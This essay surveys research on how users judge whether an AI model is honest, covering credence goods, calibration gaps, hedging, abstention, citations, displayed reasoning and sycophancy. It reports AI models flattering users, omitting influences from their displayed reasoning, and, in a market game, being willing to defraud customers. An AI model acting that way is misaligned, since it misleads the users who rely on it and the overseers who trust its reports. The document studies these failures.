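# How Users Judge Whether an AI System Is Honest, and What Makes Dishonest Help Visible

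## What honest help means and why users cannot see it directly

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, summarise documents, write code and give advice in ordinary language. Most of them run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. People now bring legal, medical and financial questions to these systems, and they usually see only the finished answer. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) describe this as an asymmetry of information, because the company that runs the model observes the whole process that generates the answer. Users have to judge whether the help is honest, and whether it is any good, from the answer itself and from whatever happens afterwards.

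Suppose a woman about to rent a shop pastes a forty-page lease into an assistant and asks for the main terms. The assistant returns ten clear bullet points, including the rent, the deposit, the length of the term and when she can leave early. Every point is correct, but the summary omits clause 31, which makes the tenant pay for roof repairs. She finds the summary excellent, clicks the thumbs-up button and signs the lease. She does not discover the omission until the roof leaks four years later, because the summary looked complete and she did not know to look for the missing clause.

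### Accuracy, honesty, reliability and apparent help

Accuracy is how often a system's statements are true. The lease summary is perfectly accurate because all ten of its statements are true, and an omission does not count as a false statement. Reliability is how consistently a system does what the user needs over many uses, so one lease is not enough to judge it. Someone would have to give the assistant a hundred leases and count the summaries that leave out a costly clause. Apparent help is a response that wins the user's approval without serving the user's purpose, intentionally or not. The tenant got apparent help because she was pleased with the summary but did not find out what she was signing, which was what she wanted to know.

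Honesty takes more explaining, because nobody agrees on whether a language model has beliefs in the way a person does. A definition that avoids the dispute is agreement between what a system states and what its other behaviour shows it to hold true, including what it states about its own work. "Hold true" makes no claim about consciousness. If the assistant gives the same answer about early termination in fresh conversations, under five different phrasings, with nothing in the question to favour one answer, then that answer is the best available evidence of what the system holds true. A summary that gives a different answer conflicts with it. (The MASK benchmark, a set of test questions for language models, relies on a comparison of this kind.)

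A statement can be honest but inaccurate, or accurate but dishonest. The summary's line "The tenant may leave after three years" could be either, depending on the facts behind it.

| What the lease provides | What the system answers everywhere else | The case |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | Three years | True and believed: accurate and honest |
| Five years | Three years | False but believed: inaccurate and honest, a plain mistake |
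| Five years | Five years | False and not believed: inaccurate and dishonest |
| Three years | Five years | True but not believed: accurate and dishonest |

An assistant can easily say something true that it does not believe. Suppose a user's lease lets her leave after three years, but the assistant has misread it as binding her for five. She mentions that she is counting on leaving after three, and the assistant agrees with her. What it said is true, but the assistant would also have agreed if she were wrong, so its agreement is no evidence that she is right.

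The tenant reads the same words in every row of the table. She can check whether the line is accurate by opening the lease, but she cannot tell from the line whether it is honest, because that depends on how it fits with answers in conversations she never had. The difference also matters for repairing the system, since improving how it reads contracts would fix the plain mistake but would not help a system that already gives the right answer elsewhere and a wrong one here.

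The missing roof clause is a harder case than any of the four. Suppose she goes back and asks who pays for the roof, and the assistant correctly answers that she does. This would not show that the omission was dishonest, because her question points the model to clause 31, which it may have missed while summarising. The case for dishonesty would be much stronger if the assistant had also said that it had listed every term likely to cost her money, and if it regularly put roof repairs near the top when asked to rank the expensive clauses in the same lease. Its claim about its own work would then conflict with its other behaviour.

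### Deception as an effect and deception as an aim

People call systems "deceptive" in two senses, and arguments about AI honesty often switch between them. On the traditional philosophical account, to deceive someone is to cause them to hold a false belief on purpose. On a behavioural account, a system deceives if it regularly leaves people with false beliefs, whatever is happening inside it. The lease summary left the tenant with a false belief about her liabilities, but that does not show whether the system aimed to mislead her.

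The behavioural account describes something researchers can measure, and it covers the harm the user suffers. It also fits cases where nobody sets out to mislead. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, use media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for misleading effects that come from a technology's ordinary working. They argue that the ease of use, friendliness and smooth conversation that make a chatbot helpful also make its errors hard to notice, and that users contribute by filling gaps with expectations from human conversation. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, but it cites a study by Zhan and colleagues of how people perceive deceptive behaviour in language models, in which over-simplified answers were the most frequent kind. A lease summary that omits the roof clause is an example of such an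 answer.

The behavioural account is too broad. It counts a stopped clock as deceptive because the clock gives people false beliefs, yet that label explains nothing about the clock. Intention, or something that functions like it, affects what a system will do next. If a system misleads because of a fixed weakness, it will probably mislead in the same places tomorrow, so testers can find those places and warn people about them. But a system that misleads in pursuit of a goal might answer correctly wherever a tester is likely to look. Blame also depends on intention, in law and in ordinary life. However, there is no agreed method for identifying a language model's intentions, and if the definition of deception required one, the tenant would have no word for what happened to her.

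The definition of honesty above falls between the two accounts. It relies only on observable behaviour, but it excludes the stopped clock because the clock would be wrong if someone checked it at another time.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists studied the tenant's problem in markets for repairs and medicine long before chatbots existed. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities and experience qualities. A buyer can determine a search quality by inspecting the product before purchase; Nelson's example is the style of a dress. Buyers learn about an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after purchase. Both kinds give the buyer some power over the seller, because a shopper can leave without a dress that doesn't match its advertisement and can stop buying a brand of tuna after disliking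 it.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard example. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can usually tell afterwards whether the service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary. A customer whose car runs with a new gearbox may not know whether the old one needed replacing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways an expert can exploit this. The expert can undertreat by providing a cheap service when the problem needs an expensive one, overtreat by providing an expensive service when a cheap one would do, or overcharge by billing for work that was not done.

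All three have counterparts in AI services. The lease summary is undertreatment, and it is worse than the garage's because the tenant cannot see that the service fell short until water comes through the ceiling. An agent overtreats when it runs for an hour on a question that one search would settle. A provider can overcharge wherever it bills by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that a model produces. Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of the answer "Damascus", which a model might generate as two tokens and a provider might report as four. The customer sees the same text either way and cannot prove how many tokens the model generated. They show that providers have the incentive and opportunity to overcharge, but not that any company does so.

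Only some of what an AI assistant provides is a credence good. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey article, recommends applying Nelson's categories to a good's attributes instead of to the good itself, and they make sense for AI only when applied this way. Users see an answer's length, tone and format at once, along with its price and speed. Code is largely an experience good because users can run it to see whether it works, and a recipe is one because they can see whether the cake rises. But Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, point out that a program may fail only in edge cases, and vegetables bottled from a recipe can taste fine and be unsafe to store. A legal opinion is mostly a credence good for a layperson, who may never face the dispute that would test it. Personal advice is too, because someone who follows an assistant's suggestion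 to leave a job never learns how staying would have turned out.

One assistant can therefore supply all three within ten minutes. The shopkeeper asks it to shorten an email she wrote, and she can check the whole result before she sends it. She asks for a spreadsheet formula and finds out whether it works by using it. Then she asks whether she may deduct the cost of the shop fittings from her taxes this year. If the answer is wrong, she will find out only if the tax office writes to her.

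The user's knowledge matters as much as the task. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with a medical education may face no credence problem, and they cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a doctor or a doctor's relative. This gap is what one would expect if experts treat informed customers differently, but it doesn't directly measure unnecessary operations, because doctors' families may differ from other families in health or in willingness to have surgery. A property lawyer would immediately notice that the summary leaves out the roof clause. But a lawyer who has to read all forty pages to check the summary has saved no time by asking for one.

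Some direct evidence indicates that people cannot judge the quality of machine advice by using it. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave 1,263 online participants an estimation task with advice from an algorithm, and found that the participants could not verify how good the algorithm was. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped people recognise its bias, but their decisions got markedly worse. Revealing the correct answer after every round improved their decisions. An estimation task is very different from a conversation with a chatbot, and the experimenters knew the correct answers and could reveal them, which the tenant's assistant cannot do. Still, the result suggests that the credence problem comes partly from missing feedback, and that telling people more about the machine is a poor substitute for that feedback.

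### Why competition may not solve the problem

An obvious reply is that companies compete, and a company whose assistant drops clauses from leases will lose customers to one whose assistant does not. Nelson's argument shows where this reply is weak, since the customer's power to walk away depends on her noticing. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, uses a small market game that makes the point in numbers. A customer has either a serious problem or a minor one, with equal probability, and a cure is worth 10. The thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and cures both problems. The cheap one costs 2 and cures only the minor problem. If the customer cannot verify the treatment and the expert is not liable for the outcome, a purely self-interested expert always supplies the cheap treatment and charges the higher of the two posted prices, *p*. The customer can then expect

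½(10 − *p*) − ½*p* = 5 − *p*.

Customers earn 1.6 if they stay away, and prices are whole numbers, so they come in at any price up to 3. Competition between the experts pushes the price down to exactly 3. Customers then earn 2 on average, which is more than they would earn by staying away, but every customer with a serious problem still leaves uncured.

Real people do somewhat better than this prediction, because many experts are more honest than pure self-interest would make them and many customers are more trusting. When Erlei put language models on both sides of the market, without liability, no transactions succeeded. The model experts priced aggressively and would have defrauded customers, and the model customers stayed away. Markets did much better when human experts could choose an AI's objective and customers could see the choice. A one-shot game with explicit payoffs differs greatly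 from an assistant summarising a lease, so this is weak evidence of how often chatbots cheat anyone. It does suggest that using language models does not by itself make dealings honest.

Economists disagree about how far markets alone can keep experts honest. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, prices are enough if customers are alike, diagnosis and treatment come as a package, and customers can either verify the treatment or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. Chiu and Karni, whose customers differ in patience and in the cost of seeking a second opinion, find no equilibrium without fraud. AI users are more like Chiu and Karni's customers, since they range from lawyers to teenagers, and they cannot observe how the model arrived at its answer. Liability is also a weak safeguard. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which simulates such markets with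 OpenAI's GPT-5.1, notes that fraud or negligence by an expert is often impossible to prove.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, in a paper not yet peer reviewed, that the garage analogy has a limit. A mechanic looks at one customer's car and decides what to tell that customer, but an AI company might not tailor its service to each user in that way, and it gains nothing in particular from hiding clause 31. Still, an AI user, like the garage customer, cannot tell good advice from bad. She therefore rewards what she can see, and a company that invests in reducing errors may earn little from it compared with one that invests in speed.

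### From the answer back to the developer

The tenant's approval can affect the system itself as well as the sale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model typically learns to predict those ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. Like the tenant, a rater who has not read the lease cannot see directly whether an answer about it is honest.

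Users see less of the work when the AI system is an agent, which carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent might collect three leases from a letting agency's website, compare them and email the landlord. The user then reads a short report on steps she did not watch.

A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's test results and known faults at release. It can contain measurements that no single user could make, such as how often an error occurs over thousands of runs. The developer that writes the card usually also runs many of the tests.

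The tenant looks in the answer for cues, the visible features from which a user infers quality. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) note that search based on a language model offers fewer reliable cues to accuracy than an ordinary web search. She judges the answer from these cues and from what she has learned in earlier use. She may then rate it, and the developer may use her rating, with many others, to train the next version. Testing can catch differences in honesty that her rating missed, because a tester can ask the same question in many ways and already knows what clause 31 contains. Disclosure then makes some of those findings available to the next person with a lease to sign.

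## What users read from an answer: wording, length, sources and shown reasoning

The tenant could probably have explained that her lease summary looked good because it was tidy, ran to ten points and never sounded unsure. None of these features depended on whether the summary included clause 31. A cue helps a user only if she trusts answers more when it is present and less when it is missing, and if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. A cue that appears at random is worse than none if users rely on it.

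The evidence on how people respond to cues, such as confident wording or cited sources, is better than the evidence on whether those cues indicate a correct answer. Researchers can test how people respond by adding a cue to some answers at random. But random assignment removes any link between the cue and correctness, so the same experiment can't show whether the cue indicates correctness in a real product. That requires collecting the product's answers and checking them, and the result goes out of date with each new model.

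### The model's confidence and the user's

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and chooses among them. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can treat the probability the model gave to its chosen letter as its confidence. For a short free answer, the researcher can ask the model whether the answer is true and use the probability it gives to "true". Chat products don't usually display these numbers, so users see only the words and judge for themselves how likely they are to be right.

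In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured two differences between the model's confidence and the user's. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

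For calibration they use the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |conf(*B*ₘ) − acc(*B*ₘ)|

*N* is the number of answers, |*B*ₘ| the number in bin *m*, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. Perfect calibration gives zero. For discrimination they use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

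AUC = (pairs in which the right answer received more confidence) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The calibration gap is the user's ECE minus the model's, and the discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the user's.

Suppose the assistant answers four questions about the lease and gets two of them right.

| Question | Answer | Model's confidence | Tenant's confidence |
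|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Right | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Deposit | Right | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Subletting | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Rent review | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The ECE calculation uses two confidence bins, below and above 0.5. The model has one answer in the lower bin, where its confidence is 0.2 too high. Its three answers in the upper bin have an average confidence of 0.73, and two of the three are right, so its confidence there is 0.07 too high. Its ECE is ¼ × 0.2 + ¾ × 0.067, or 0.10. All four of the tenant's estimates fall in the upper bin and average 0.875, but only half the answers are right, so her ECE is 0.375. The calibration gap is therefore 0.275. The four answers form four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model ranks every pair correctly except the deposit and subletting pair, so its AUC is 0.75. The tenant ranks two pairs correctly, so her AUC is 0.5, and the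 discrimination gap is 0.25.

Users can become better calibrated without getting better at discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the tenant learned that the assistant is right half the time and gave every answer a confidence of 0.5, she would be perfectly calibrated but still not know which clause to look up. For someone with an hour to check answers, discrimination is more useful.

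### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States. Each saw forty questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Of the participants, 122 saw the models' default explanations. The last column of the table is a simulation based on a second experiment, which varied the wording of the explanations independently of the model's confidence. The simulation counts only the ratings where the wording happened to match the confidence.

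| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

People who read the default explanations did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the calibration gap almost disappears, at 0.024, but the discrimination gap is the widest of the three, at 0.188. The questions differed as well as the model, so this comparison proves little. Still, one would expect this pattern as models improve, because people's high confidence in the answers comes closer to the models' actual accuracy on average, but people still can't pick out the wrong ones.

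The researchers chose questions that spread the model's confidence evenly, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those the participants saw. Expecting 85% from the model is reasonable, so the choice of questions probably accounts for part of the participants' overconfidence. It doesn't explain why they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a mixture of easy and hard questions should, if anything, make that easier.

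Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one 34, while some participants got only a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in bare statements. The Bayes factor for long against short was 25, so the data were 25 times likelier if length mattered than if it didn't. But the extra words didn't help people spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistics favoured no real difference. The researchers conclude that people read shallowly and used length as a stand-in for quality.

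People also favour length when they bring their own questions. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website for seven weeks on which visitors put a question to two anonymous models with web search and could vote for the better answer. The site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. To see which features go with winning, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength *s* and predicts the odds that A's answer beats B's:

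log odds = *s*A − *s*B + β(*x*A − *x*B)

Here *x* is a feature of the answer, such as its length, on a normalised scale. The coefficient β for length was 0.334, so one unit more of length multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.4. On simple factual questions β was less than half as large, at 0.156. A longer answer may contain something the visitor wanted, so preferring it is not always a mistake. Still, a user who takes length as a sign of correctness is relying on a cue that did nothing for discrimination when Steyvers and colleagues varied it. (Warmth and agreement can also win approval that a correct answer would have to earn.)

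### Saying "I'm not sure"

Wording did much better than length in the same experiment. The models' explanations sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and people's confidence in the answers rose at each step. The researchers then tested the effect of matching the wording to the model's own confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, this meant an unsure explanation when the model's confidence was 0.65 or less, a somewhat sure one up to 0.75, and a sure one above that. Both gaps narrowed for all three models (see the last column of the table).

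No participant used a system that chose its wording like this. The researchers also picked the thresholds that worked best on their own data, which inflates the result. When they averaged over every setting they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, which is weaker than with the best thresholds but still better than with default explanations. So people respond to expressed doubt, and the model has useful information to express.

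In the multiple-choice experiments, judging the model's answers better did not make participants' own answers more accurate. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer about colliding carts was doubtful, but they didn't know enough physics to correct it. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model. The tenant is in a better position, because if she is warned that the subletting answer may be wrong, she can check the lease or ask a lawyer.

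An earlier experiment suggests that the wording of a hedge matters. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For some participants, half of the engine's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". These participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis attributed the improvement to less overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong. Impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

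The hedges in that experiment appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they gave no information about which answers were correct. People probably did better with them because the engine was no more accurate than a coin toss, so anything that made people doubt it and look elsewhere was bound to help. With an assistant that is right nineteen times in twenty, the same random hedges would mostly lead people to reject correct answers.

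Whether users should heed a hedge therefore depends on when models hedge, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several studies. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to favor decisiveness over expressing doubt, so they hedge little. Harsha and colleagues (2023) found that models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the explanation's quality. Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when people most need them explained. Many such evaluations cover only a few models, and those from 2023 may not apply to current ones. The problem also looks fixable, since Eikema and colleagues (2025) used further training to make hedges better match actual uncertainty.

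A product could show uncertainty visually instead of putting it into words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this on 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single bar for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no display of uncertainty.

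More detail did not make people more careful. Those who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no display. Those who saw the diagram did fewer web searches and checked fewer of the links, apparently because they treated the scores as a check already done. The bar and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and none of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays differed in both their picture and their method of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't show which caused the differences.

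The red shading marks words to which the model gave a low probability, but a word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to truth. If the assistant writes "lessor" where "landlord" would have done as well, the word may turn red even though the sentence is correct, while a wrong figure for the rent would stay unshaded if the model gave it a high probability. Of all these ways to express doubt, a plain first-person statement tied to the model's own confidence has the best support, but it loses its value if the product adds it regardless of that confidence.

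### Declining to answer

Abstention goes further than hedging because an assistant that declines to answer, or says "I don't know", gives the user nothing to overrely on. The refusal is informative if it falls on questions the model would have got wrong. Abstaining could also change how people treat the answers they do receive, an effect that Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

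The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. For each one, they chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether it was right. One group had an AI that always gave advice. The other group read that the AI would give advice when it judged its input beneficial, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed only "No advice available." The researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

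The effect depended on how good people thought they were with money. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with an AI that sometimes abstained. Among the other 340, it was 73.4% and 68.1% respectively. The two groups' reactions differed significantly, but the fall among less confident users was not significant on its own, so the study doesn't establish that abstention makes them less likely to accept advice. Actual skill at the tasks did not predict the reaction.

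The AI's abstentions seem to have mostly kept self-rated experts willing to take its advice, rather than making them more willing. Before the AI first withheld advice, experts in both groups accepted it at similar rates when their own choice had been poor. Afterwards, the rate fell from 56.7% to 41.4% among experts who always received advice and rose from 60.6% to 67.2% among those whose AI sometimes abstained. Experts in the abstaining group also reported less mental effort, while other users reported the same effort either way. The researchers think that people who trust their own judgment get tired of weighing it against a machine's. This explanation is plausible but not established, because participants rated their effort only at the end.

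Abstention may be an unreliable sign of honesty. Participants in this experiment believed that the AI's abstentions were meaningful, but it abstained at random, and the advice it did give was always sound. A real assistant that abstained just as arbitrarily and gave fallible advice the rest of the time might gain the same extra trust from confident users without deserving it. Developers also have reasons to avoid abstention, because many benchmarks reward a guess over an honest "I don't know".

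### Citations

A citation should be the best cue in an answer, since it tells the user where to check. Only users who open the link get that benefit, but the link also affects those who don't. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites controlled studies with mixed results: access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when they only weakly support the text.

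In Search Arena, where users vote between two answers, answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209). Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims, fetch the page cited for each claim and decide whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so one more unit of either multiplied an answer's odds of winning by roughly 1.3. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on votes.

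These are correlations. Answers with many citations may have been better in ways the analysis missed, and people may vote for an answer without believing every line of it. The labels also came from a language model and may contain errors. But if people had been reading the sources closely, irrelevant citations would be very unlikely to do almost exactly as well as good ones. The simplest explanation is that visitors noticed the links but did not follow them.

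Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media were slightly more likely to win, while those that cited Wikipedia were slightly more likely to lose. Users may have had good reason to reject the Wikipedia answers. The researchers found that the cited articles were often too long and broad for the question, or too old for a question about recent news.

Irrelevant citations are also hard to recognise. In the cases the researchers inspected, a model might cite a page on a related subject, invent a connection, or draw an inference that departed slightly from the page. Suppose the assistant tells the tenant that landlords in her city must repair roofs and links to the city's housing code. If the code applies only to homes, it doesn't cover her shop, and she will find this out only by reading it. How far she can trust an unopened link depends on how often that product's links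 support the sentences beside them, and she can't learn that by counting links. The Search Arena answers date from spring 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models, so these data can't show how often citations in current products support the text.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for questions about research papers that links each claim in an answer to the evidence for it. Twenty-six people used both this interface and an ordinary one. They reported less trust in the language model when they could see the links, but their measured reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest change. An older experiment suggests that showing people evidence can also make them overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with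 the help of retrieved text and some with a model's explanations. Even when they judged wrongly, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was higher with retrieved text than with explanations alone.

A citation is therefore still useful because it lets users check the answer, but it may do harm when they don't check, because they reward it equally whether or not it supports the text.

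### Displayed reasoning

Many assistants now work through a problem in writing before they answer, and show the user some of that text. This could help users judge whether the answer is honest. A person who can follow the steps might notice a mistake, or see that the model switched between two readings of a clause.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 people who played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula based on all three decided who was a good hire. Participants chose, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and chose again, earning money for correct choices. For the first twenty candidates, both they and the AI had only the education and experience scores. For the next twenty, participants also saw personality fit,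 which had the most weight in the formula, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and another saw three.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
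| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it more, even when they knew that it lacked the most important fact about the candidate, and they benefited less from knowing that fact themselves. The loss was small, at two or three points of accuracy, and everybody still did better with the extra information than without it. When participants knew no more than the AI, trusting it more helped slightly. But seeing the reasoning increased trust by the same amount in both situations, so it didn't help people tell when to rely on the AI.

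Three lines of reasoning persuaded people no more than one did, which differs from the effect of length in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The brief version may already have been long enough to impress readers. The result may also partly reflect how the researchers prepared the text, since every line of reasoning ended at the AI's recommendation. Raw reasoning that doubles back and contradicts itself might make readers more cautious. Participants also got no feedback, whereas someone making a real hiring decision would see how the new employee turned out.

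The tenant often knows things that her assistant does not. For example, she may have seen buckets under the shop's ceiling. The experiment suggests that if the assistant reasons neatly to the conclusion that the lease is a good deal, she may give that evidence less weight than it deserves.

Displayed reasoning can also leave out what produced the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that developers use reasoning to improve a model's performance, and that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini show users a shortened version of it. A step can be lost when the company shortens the text. It can also be missing from the full text, because the model writes the reasoning, and training that rewards right answers doesn't require the model to record everything that influenced them. Yanda Chen and a group at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting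 hints in test questions and looking for cases where a hint changed the answer. They found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

The same thing could happen with the lease. Suppose the tenant writes that she has already fallen in love with the shop, and this makes the assistant more likely to call the terms fair. The reasoning on her screen might cover the rent, the deposit and the notice period but leave out her remark. Every step could be sensible, and she still couldn't tell from the text that a more neutral question would have got a less favourable answer.

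Some faults in reasoning are easier to find than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) distinguishes between incomplete reasoning, inconsistent reasoning and reasoning that makes things up. A careful reader can catch an inconsistency from the text alone. If the answer is about a lease, she can catch an invented clause by checking the lease. Incomplete reasoning is much harder to notice because she has to know what should have been there. A contradiction in the assistant's reasoning gives her good grounds to distrust the answer, but a smooth argument gives her little reason to trust it.

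## Why agreement passes for honesty

When an answer matches what a user already believes, she has no reason to check it. Suppose a tenant thinks her lease lets her sublet the upstairs room. She will probably check the lease if the assistant says it doesn't, but start looking for a subtenant if the assistant says it does. She therefore tends to catch the assistant's mistakes when it wrongly contradicts her and miss them when it wrongly agrees. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reviews older psychological research consistent with this, which found that people tend to accept positive feedback without scrutiny and resist feedback that conflicts with their views.

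Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or sound advice. Users sometimes notice sycophancy about facts. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, those whose model went along with factual errors trusted it only 58% of the time during the task and reported less trust in it afterwards. But many questions people ask assistants have no answer to look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her statement but still tells her what she hoped to hear.

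The wording often hides the agreement too. Stanford's news article on the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), notes that the models rarely told users outright that they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language instead. One user asked whether he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model's answer sounded like analysis. It called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine desire to understand the relationship, but never mentioned that he had lied to her.

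### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human judgments on three sets of messages. The first had 3,027 requests for personal advice, with replies from Reddit users or professional columnists. The second had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The third had 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

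The models affirmed the writer in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. On the advice requests, their endorsement rate was 48% higher than the human rate of 39%. In the paper's headline figure, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

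That zero comes from how the researchers chose the posts. A second group of human readers would also disagree with some of the verdicts, so not every disagreement with a verdict is sycophancy. The researchers report, however, that the result held up against other baselines, including judgments from paid online workers. For the advice requests and harmful acts, the rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, typically 885 of the 3,027 advice answers and 1,432 of the 6,560 answers about harmful acts. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced many of these models.

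### What affirmation does to the person who asked

The same researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after sycophantic replies, on a scale from 1 to 7.

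| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the same model again. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

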